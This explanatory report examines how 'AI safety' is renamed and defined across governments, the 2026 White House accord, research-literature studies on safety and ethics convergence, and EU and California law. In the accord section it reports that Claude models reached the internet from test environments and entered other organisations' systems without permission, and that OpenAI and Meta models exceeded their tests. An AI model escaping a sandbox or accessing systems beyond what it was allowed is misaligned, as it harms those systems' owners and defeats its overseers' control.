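In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had first met a year earlier, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a method but not what members measure or why. Members were already running evaluations together. In a 2025 exercise, for instance, they tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or carried out cyberattacks.

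Japan, South Korea and Singapore kept "safety" in the names of their institutes after Britain and the United States dropped it. Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, weeks before the network also dropped the word.

India called its meeting in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of seven themes, alongside subjects such as jobs, science and access to computing power. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, contrasts the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on safety with the New Delhi text, which it quotes on "the importance of security in AI systems" and "industry-led voluntary measures". That wording suited the American position. The head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, had spoken in New Delhi for national "AI sovereignty"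 and against global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### One Chinese word for both

The British renaming is hard to translate into Chinese because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". If a translator uses the ordinary word for each, the old and new names are identical, so the translator has to add the English or choose a less common term to show the change.

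When Chinese officials publish in English, they translate *anquan* as "security" or "safety" depending on the subject. It is "security" in the Data Security Law but "safety" in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and updated in 2025. The committee's own name also contains *anquan*, translated there as part of "cybersecurity", so an English reader could easily assume that the framework is about accidents while the committee deals with hacking.

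The 2024 framework covers stolen data, cyberattacks, unreliable models, discrimination and machines that escape human control. It lists the last two together under "ethical risks", a grouping that would surprise many people in both English-speaking communities. So a Chinese official who signs a declaration on AI safety may have a wider subject in mind than a British official who now works on AI security. Officials still decide which risks to test for, so the shared word doesn't by itself make Chinese policy broader.

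### What the 2026 accord means by safety

In June 2026 the Trump administration still preferred other words to "safety", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on an executive order that month uses the phrase "innovation and security". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Anthropic then described four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models had gone beyond their tests.

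On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Neither title contains "safety", but the signatories agreed that each company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

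They promised four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
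4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

The list does not include discrimination, privacy or jobs. Its scope is narrower than that of the promises companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, which included tests for bias, but the oversight procedures are more extensive. The accord applies named teams, internal checks, outside audits and reports to the board, all familiar from the compliance side of responsible AI, to alignment.

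New York's hiring law specifies which result an auditor must calculate. Under the accord, an auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company that set modest goals for its controls could pass. How demanding the audits are will depend largely on the standards, which the accord leaves to later meetings between the companies.

The agreement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described this kind of self-regulation as largely a positive step that left other questions open.

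In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It soon told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team "to monitor model safety", hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

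### "Super Intelligence" for everything

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed a separate order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policies.

People who worry about extinction use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that outdoes the best human minds at nearly everything. The order uses the term for anything that already counts as AI under a federal statute. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. Under that definition, software that ranks CVs counts as superintelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*,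 a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that the "super intelligence" in the accord's title also just means AI.

The order therefore changed no legal duties, but Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expected it to cause trouble for people who run AI governance programmes and now need to match two terms. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

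Agencies have followed it unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that describes an international agreement as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use "SI" only for a model that was at least close to real superintelligence. Trump broadened the meaning of "superintelligence" mainly as praise, but people who needed the narrow meaning lost a convenient word for it, as happened with Kamala Harris's use of "existential" in 2023.

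### How much of the work changed

| Change | Added | Dropped or moved | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | Criminal misuse team | Bias, now left to the ministry | Tests for weapons and cyberattacks, research on loss of control |
| US partners' agreement, March 2025 | "Ideological bias" | Three terms from the list of skills | The partnership itself |
| US institute, June 2025 | Checks on adversaries' models, resistance to foreign rules | Advice on discrimination | Place in NIST, voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
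| International network, December 2025 | A name based on measurement | "Safety" in the name | Cooperation on testing |
| Federal word for AI, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" | "AI" in agencies' own writing | The statutory definition |

Neither the British nor the American government announced a budget when it renamed its institute. In both countries, work on weapons and cyberattacks continued, but work on discrimination was dropped. The accord differs from the renamings because it calls for companies to have teams and auditors that they may not have had before.

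### Why the names changed

Each side accused the other of censorship. Lutnick thought that officials had used safety and security as an excuse to control speech. After Trump decided that agencies should buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias", a commentator writing for Brookings, a think tank, complained that a government that decides which answers count as ideological sounded like a censor. This quarrel explains the American edits well, since officials kept the tests for weapons and removed terms connected with fairness and misinformation. It may also explain why the British announcement mentioned freedom of speech, although the institute had done little noticeable work on it. Vance had just complained about European censorship, and British ministers wanted good relations with Washington.

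The British and American governments also turned to national security in practice. The AI Now Institute saw the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI. It warned that these systems have weaknesses that could endanger national security. In the United States, CAISI was to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and the head of national intelligence now chairs the task force that deals with the companies.

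The evidence for industry pressure is weaker. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift". The British government announced an agreement with Anthropic alongside the new name, and the Commerce Department described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government. These facts show that businesses liked the change or stood to gain from it, but not that they caused it.

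Hogarth said the new name described the existing work more exactly. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, likewise saw the American institute's "core mission" as continuing under another name. "Security" is probably the better word for work on fraud, cyberattacks and weapons. But *AI Safety vs. AI Security* reserves "security" for deliberate attacks, and would class a model that escapes control by accident as a safety problem. The British institute still studies such models, and the new name fits that part of its work less well than the old one did.

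That weakness became more obvious in 2026. When Claude entered other organisations' systems during tests, the immediate problem was that a model had done something its developer did not intend, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had called an accident in 2016. Officials could call a stolen model or a terrorist's chatbot a security threat, but an auditor hired to find out why a company's own model had exceeded its limits needed another word, and most people in the industry still used "safety".

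## What publication records show about convergence

Researchers take longer than officials to combine two vocabularies. Officials can do it by editing a declaration, but researchers have to read each other's work, take up each other's problems and eventually write papers together. Three recent studies searched thousands of papers for signs of this.

The main results of these three studies seem to conflict. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, find that safety and ethics researchers mostly co-author papers with people in their own field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find signs that the two literatures are becoming more alike. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, find that safety papers now outnumber ethics papers at the main conferences but seldom mention harm to people.

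| Study | Papers | Where they come from | How the researchers sorted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 (2020 to 2025) | 12 conferences | By keywords, after a language model removed irrelevant papers |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 (to July 2025) | FAccT and AIES for ethics; an existing collection, 35 organisations and individual authors for safety | By source |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 (2020 to 2025) | 10 conferences | With language models that read titles and abstracts |

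The last sample is large because it includes nearly everything the ten conferences accepted in their main programmes. Only 6,408 of those papers were about ethics or safety.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "disparate impact" for ethics. They found 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords, 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords, and just 609 that matched both. They scored each author by adding up the keyword matches across that person's papers, and kept the 4,564 people who had written at least two.

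They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They took all pairs of authors who had written at least one paper together and calculated the share in which both authors came from the same field.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety and have all written with one another. Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe work on ethics. Xavier has written with Yasmin, and Yasmin with Zoe. Chloe and Xavier have written together too. Five of the six co-authorship links join people from the same field, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%. Four links involve a safety researcher, and three of those are within safety (75%). Three links involve an ethics researcher, and two of those are within ethics (67%).

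Randomly reassigning the six labels while keeping the links would give a baseline for judging whether 83% is high. Any two people would then have a 2 in 5 chance of sharing a label, so homophily would average 40%.

The real network looks much like this small one. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, they almost never got a figure as high.

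They describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively in one field, which can't be quite right. Under their strict rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never share a paper, because any keyword in it would count for both of them. About half of the 4,564 authors (2,328) were mixed, and at least some of them must have been counted as safety or ethics authors. The arithmetic supports this. If there are only two groups, then for every link between them there are about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83.1%, are within a group.

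When each author is assigned to one side, about four in five collaborations are between authors on the same side. Many of those authors have used some of the other side's vocabulary, but that may not mean much. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a privacy researcher could be classed as mixed for using one of those words once.

### How much depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. They looked at the shortest paths connecting authors through joint papers. In an example network, the shortest path from Ana to Zoe runs through Chloe, Xavier and Yasmin. All nine shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher use the link between Chloe and Xavier.

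In the real network, the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, carried 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. A few very well-connected people will carry many of the paths between almost any two groups, so this figure alone doesn't show that the connection between the fields is fragile. If Ana, Chloe and Yasmin were the safety researchers and the other three worked on ethics, seven of the nine routes would still involve Chloe or Xavier.

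Roytburg and Miller also ran this comparison. When they kept the real links but shuffled the labels, the top 1% carried 52.9% of the paths. Only about five of the 58 percentage points are therefore related to the divide between safety and ethics, a statistically significant but small difference. Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network as a whole, in which a few prolific people write with many others.

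The same goes for the claim of "extreme fragility". Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the share of paths carried by the top 1% to zero, but the figure also fell to zero when the labels were shuffled and when the links were rewired at random.

The paper's abstract says that 5% of *papers* account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and the abstract of the version published in July 2026 repeats this. This appears to be a mistake, because the results give 88.1% for the top 5% of *authors*. That figure is 86.4% when the labels are shuffled, so it is even weaker evidence about the divide.

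The stronger evidence of distance is the share of author pairs connected within five steps. Among safety–ethics pairs, 16.9% were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected, compared with 23.6% within safety, so an ethics researcher was slightly less likely to be connected to a random colleague in ethics than to a random safety researcher. Part of the apparent gap between the two communities may therefore reflect a loosely connected ethics literature.

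The biggest limitation for the question of convergence is that Roytburg and Miller combined all the years into one network, so they measured a gap but not whether it was closing. They also left out preprints, and the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest conferences weren't yet available.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

Researchers can take the other field seriously without writing papers with its members. To look for this, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on "engagement" and "integration". Engagement is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions or the tensions between the two fields. Integration is how far it brings the concerns of both into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

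| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Keeps to its own field | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Covers both sets of concerns without discussing the tensions | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's view of the problem | 32 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Discusses the disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 |

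Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers whose full text was available. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a deliberate refusal to engage, often in the name of neutrality, but a low score can't show that anyone refused. A paper on how an algorithm handles noisy data may have no reason to mention discrimination. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Without the same figures for another pair of neighbouring fields, it is hard to know whether these rates are unusual or normal for specialists.

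The other 163 papers show differences between the two fields. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%), for instance by arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers were about twice as likely to fall into the coexistence category and somewhat less than twice as likely to attempt bridging. The percentages for confrontational papers rest on very few papers, 26 in ethics and 6 in safety.

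The fields meet most directly over value alignment. About 31% of both bridging and confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning as a way of reducing risk, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, which turns people's preferences into scores, came up in 25% of bridging papers, 38% of confrontational papers and 10% of disengaged papers.

A typical bridging paper applies a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a reward model should represent. A confrontational paper is more likely to deny that contested values can be combined into a single target for a machine. OpenAI's researchers faced the same problem in 2022, when they asked whom they were aligning their model to. Alignment is therefore both a shared subject for the two fields and a specific point of disagreement.

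The two fields hardly ever engage with each other on engineering. About 20% of disengaged papers dealt with robustness against errors and attacks, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers did. Papers in the three rarer modes also tended to mention discrimination as a risk more often than other papers (42% to 50%, against 35%) but to propose fairness methods less often (18% to 25%, against 30%). After Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh correct for the number of comparisons they made, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, people who write about the other field adopt its concerns more readily than its methods.

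The two fields could easily work together on evaluation. An ethics paper in the sample argues that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. A safety paper warns that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may have learned to detect something else, such as the word "not". Both papers are concerned that tests don't measure what they are supposed to. By contrast, only six of the 163 papers considered what happens when many AI systems interact, a problem that doesn't belong to either field.

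The reliability of the four modes depends on the scoring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was fairly weak, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Agreement then rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

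The higher agreement figures partly measure how persuasive the model was, so the lower ones are a better guide to independent agreement, although reading the model's reasons may well have corrected some human mistakes. A different scorer would probably still find that most papers ignore the other field, but might not split the remaining papers into 72, 59 and 32. The humans also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had first called disengaged. If the model was wrong about 2% of all such papers, it missed nearly 70, which is more than the bridging category contains.

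### Whether the writing is becoming more alike

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the two literatures without sorting papers by topic. They used a language model called SentenceBERT to turn each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is to treat each list as an arrow and look at the angle between them. If the arrows are a and b, their cosine similarity is

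(a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

You get the top part by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products, and the bottom part by multiplying the arrows' lengths. The fraction equals 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning, but suppose there were only two. The first measures how much an abstract concerns the treatment of people, and the second measures how much it concerns the behaviour of models. An ethics abstract might be (4, 3) and a safety abstract (0, 5). Both arrows have length 5, so their similarity is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / 25, or 0.6. If a later safety abstract is (3, 4), its similarity to the ethics abstract is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25, or 0.96.

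The average similarity between ethics papers and safety papers from the same year rose over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared each paper with the average position of the other field, and found that safety papers were moving towards ethics more than ethics papers were moving towards safety. They report this in an appendix and used it mainly to plan the rest of the study.

They caution that many researchers now draft or polish their papers with chatbots, and if this gives everyone the same style, similarity could rise without any exchange of ideas. The worry is reasonable, but ethics researchers use chatbots too, so style alone doesn't easily explain why safety papers moved more. One way to check would be to measure how much of the rise came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

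A shift in what the two fields study seems at least as likely an explanation. In Silva and Oduro's sample, theoretical work on idealised agents fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while research on attacking and restraining language models grew. Some ethics research moved in the same direction. Papers about race and generative models, for example, rose from 1 in 2020 to about 37 in 2025. Two fields that both write about chatbots will use more of the same words, even if their research questions differ.

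### What safety papers are about

To find out what those things are, Silva and Oduro had a language model sort each paper by its main focus. A second version of the model then checked the likely ethics and safety papers in more detail.

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers the ten conferences accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Their share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and in 2025 there were 1,213 of them, fewer than safety papers for the first time.

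The share of safety abstracts that mentioned harm to people or social groups, even in one sentence, hardly changed, from 10.6% in 2020 to 2022 to 11.3% in 2023 to 2025. For ethics papers, it was 78% over the whole period. Within safety, the share varied from 2% of papers on interpretability to 22% of those on red teaming and 46% of the 13 papers on auditing. Most safety abstracts described something going wrong, but in terms of what a model does, with words such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak". Ethics abstracts more often named who was affected.

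These counts depend heavily on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro defined it narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because it resembles the one in AI companies' safety frameworks, most of which have no threshold for discrimination.

The count probably exaggerates the growth of safety research, because it classifies a paper on fooling an image classifier as "reliability" but a paper on fooling a language model as safety. A researcher who switched from image classifiers to language models in 2022 would have moved into the safety category even if she was still studying the same question.

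It also lowers the share of papers that mention people. Research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, which excludes much of the work that might have raised the 11%. A mention of catastrophic risk doesn't by itself count as a mention of harm to people, although a catastrophe would presumably harm many people.

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that both had classified. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. They classified another 31% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two studies, published within months of each other and covering many of the same conferences, agree quite well on what counts as AI ethics but very little on what counts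 as AI safety. The claim that safety has overtaken ethics holds for the narrow definition, and testing it under any other definition would require a new count.

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety conference papers, about 1%, were mainly about deception, biological risks, controlling untrusted models or testing for dangerous capabilities, even though these concerns made AI safety famous in 2023. Papers that mentioned harm to people even in passing were more common. Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training together made up 72%. Part of the reason must be that the sample excludes preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

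*Whose Safety?* is mainly about racism against Black people. Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for humanity. They argue that the scope of AI safety is similarly skewed, so that some people's suffering counts as a catastrophe and other people's counts as bias. Only 8 of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

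Those two counts follow partly from the definition, as the paper acknowledges. Other evidence depends less on that definition. Among 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm in safety terms, even though some were about safety measures that had backfired, such as toxicity filters that wrongly flag African American English. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers. This is good evidence that researchers rarely treat racism as a safety problem, but it doesn't show why. Wynter's explanation is possible, but so are more mundane ones, such as researchers' habit of sending papers on bias to the conferences that have always published them.

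Their labels are also less reliable on which papers to include. A second language model's labels agreed well with the first's on whether an abstract mentioned social harm (a kappa of 0.70), but less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to be included (0.46).

### How the results fit together

The studies conflict much less once each number goes with what it measures.

| What the researchers measured | Result | Change over time |
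|---|---|---|
| Who writes with whom | 83.1% of links stay on one side | Not measured |
| Whether papers discuss the other field | 95.4% do so little or not at all | One figure for all years |
| Wording of titles and abstracts | Safety papers are moving closer to ethics | Similarity is rising |
| Number of papers on each subject | Safety overtook ethics in 2025 | Safety grew quickly, ethics kept its share |
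| Harm to people in safety abstracts | About 11% mention it | Almost none |

The six imaginary researchers show how abstracts can become more similar even if co-authorship between the two groups doesn't increase. Suppose that in 2020 Ana, Ben and Chloe write about robots in simulated mazes, and Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe write about credit scores. By 2025 all six write about chatbots. Their abstracts share words such as "prompt", "model" and "benchmark", which raises their cosine similarity. If they still write with the same people, homophily stays at 83%. If Ana reports how often an attack succeeds and Zoe reports whom the chatbot insults, the share of safety papers that mention harm to people doesn't change either.

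Sharing a conference doesn't change this. About 97% of the safety papers and 66% of the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro found appeared at the same seven general conferences on machine learning and language. People from both fields could have attended these conferences for years without reading each other's work.

Wording is the only direct evidence that the two fields have moved towards each other, and it is also what they could most easily change without any contact. Collaboration could still be converging more slowly, but testing that would require calculating homophily separately for each year. A study of citations would also help, since people often learn from the work of researchers they will never meet.

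### Why shared problems don't lead to shared papers

Publication records contain only finished projects. Bo and colleagues, who followed their 2026 survey with 17 interviews, provide more information about projects that never started. They asked about research with human participants, such as interviews, surveys and experiments.

They presented four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction, and asked how likely, severe and imminent each one was. Technical and sociotechnical researchers gave broadly similar answers. This is striking after the quarrels of 2023, though the recruitment method favoured researchers already open to the other side.

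Researchers differed more over methods. When a risk was serious and current, sociotechnical researchers rated methods that involve people 0.74 points more useful than methods that don't, such as automated benchmarks, while technical researchers rated them 0.42 points more useful. The preference for methods that involve people weakened in every group when a risk was minor or distant. For risks that were both, the estimates imply that technical researchers would slightly prefer methods without people. Technical researchers also worked with other disciplines less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

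Some of the reasons have little to do with beliefs. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to studying people, followed by lack of money. One interviewee said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had planned an experiment on how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000, but dropped it after losing a grant. A doctoral student whose supervisor wanted higher benchmark scores described fitting the questions they cared about into work that still looked like ordinary AI research. Another researcher avoided studies with people for fear that colleagues would dismiss such work as "'woman' research".

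Some interviewees also had intellectual objections. Several thought that existing experiments with people were badly designed, and one pointed out that companies update their models too often for anyone to test every version on human participants. Bo and colleagues also worry about "human-washing", the term they use for studies that add a few participants to look rigorous, just as ethics washing adds a few principles to look responsible.

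The lower rate of collaboration among technical researchers doesn't quite support the study's conclusion that AI safety keeps to itself, because a mathematician who designs fairness algorithms also counts as a technical researcher. The gap the study found is between ways of working, and it may exist within both fields. This would help explain why bridging papers were about values and almost never about robustness. A philosopher and an alignment researcher can argue about whose values a model should follow without any equipment, but to run a joint experiment they have to agree on what counts as a result.

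### A joint association

The most deliberate attempt to bring the two communities together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Stuart Russell helped set up in 2024. According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian network affiliated with it, IASEAI works on the technical foundations of safe and ethical AI and campaigns for enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation.

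Its first conference took place at OECD headquarters in February 2025. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the statement on extinction, and the journalist Maria Ressa, known for her work on disinformation. Researchers from the German AI institute DFKI ran a workshop on collaboration across disciplines at the second conference, in Paris a year later. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate.

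Much of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's money comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, recommended grants of $1.85 million in February 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025) and $1.95 million in July 2026 (second notice with the same title, 2026). Both grants are for general support, so the association can presumably spend them on ethics as freely as on safety. But people at the conference noticed the imbalance. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence". A sociotechnical researcher thought the opportunities for the two sides to meet were superficial and "didn't quite work this year".

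Roytburg and Miller, whose paper appeared in the association's proceedings, point out that the association's call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They suggest joint tracks with reviewers from both fields, and events that require doctoral students in technical fields and the social sciences to write papers together.

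## What a broad or narrow definition changes in laws and company rules

Researchers can choose which definition of AI safety to use, but companies are bound by the definitions in laws, which can determine whether they must test a model, report an incident, withdraw a product or pay a fine. This section uses two invented cases to compare the definitions that lawmakers had adopted by December 2026. In the hiring case, applicant-ranking software wrongly rejects many qualified people from one ethnic group. In the biology case, a general-purpose model gives someone substantial help in preparing a biological attack.

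### "High-risk" and "systemic risk" in the EU

The EU AI Act covers both cases, but under separate definitions. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Whether a system is "high-risk" depends mostly on its purpose. The act lists sensitive uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the hiring software qualifies however small or simple it is. A general chatbot doesn't qualify until someone adapts it for such a use. An employer who adapts one this way takes on the developer's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

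Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, design the system so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it meets the act's requirements before they sell it. If it turns out not to comply, they must fix it or take it off the market. Employers must assign a competent person to oversee the software and tell applicants that they are using it. The maximum fine is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

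None of these duties applies yet. The legal news site Mondaq reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the starting date for hiring software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This makes bias checks easier to carry out, because an auditor can't compare selection rates by ethnicity without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law protects strictly. Until the duties apply, a rejected applicant has to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws.

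In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. It means a risk from their advanced capabilities that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model is capable enough if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

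Fundamental rights include freedom from discrimination, so this definition is broad enough for both communities. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, is narrower. Its signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination appears only in a longer list to consider when they look for other risks. A signatory therefore has to test whether its model can help with biological weapons, but could decide that the model's biases don't amount to a systemic risk.

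The amendment didn't postpone these duties. Developers must already evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and according to Mills, the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. For sixteen months, officials can enforce the rules that cover the biology case but not those written for the hiring case.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

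California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would probably fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk but not under SB 53.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk in two steps. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. Second, the model must do at least one of these things in that incident:

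- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escape the control of its developer or user

The second step excludes the hiring case. Suppose a frontier model that ranks applicants for thousands of employers wrongly rejects 25,000 people from one group, and each loses $50,000 in pay, for a total of $1.25 billion. Lawyers could argue about whether lost pay is lost property, and whether the rejections make up a single incident. But discrimination isn't on the list, so no amount of lost pay would make this a catastrophic risk.

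Lawmakers changed the bill's threshold during drafting from an earlier version that, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would have fallen short of the earlier death count, but it exceeds the final threshold.

In the biology case, the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and which thresholds and safeguards they use. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and the results. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so the law sets no common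 standard that models must meet.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If the police arrest the would-be attacker before anyone is hurt, the developer may have nothing to report. This limit seems partly deliberate, since the same committee notes in a later analysis that amendments restricted some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

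The developer could also cite an exemption for information publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, and argue that the model only repeated published papers. The state could reply that putting scattered steps in order for a beginner is a very different kind of help.

SB 53 allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a voluntary promise to withhold a model becomes enforceable. The law doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model, and the company can change its promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

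The definition of catastrophic risk also affects other parts of SB 53. Large developers must give employees who manage these risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting a catastrophic danger. A colleague who finds that a model discriminates would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower protections. But a narrow definition can also leave room for local rules. SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so if the term had included discrimination, Los Angeles might have been unable to require bias tests of those developers' models.

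From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The law doesn't require the agency to reconsider what counts as catastrophic.

SB 53 also includes a plan for a public computing cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Both communities could support that aim, but it guides a state project that depends on future funding. It places no duty on the companies that build frontier models.

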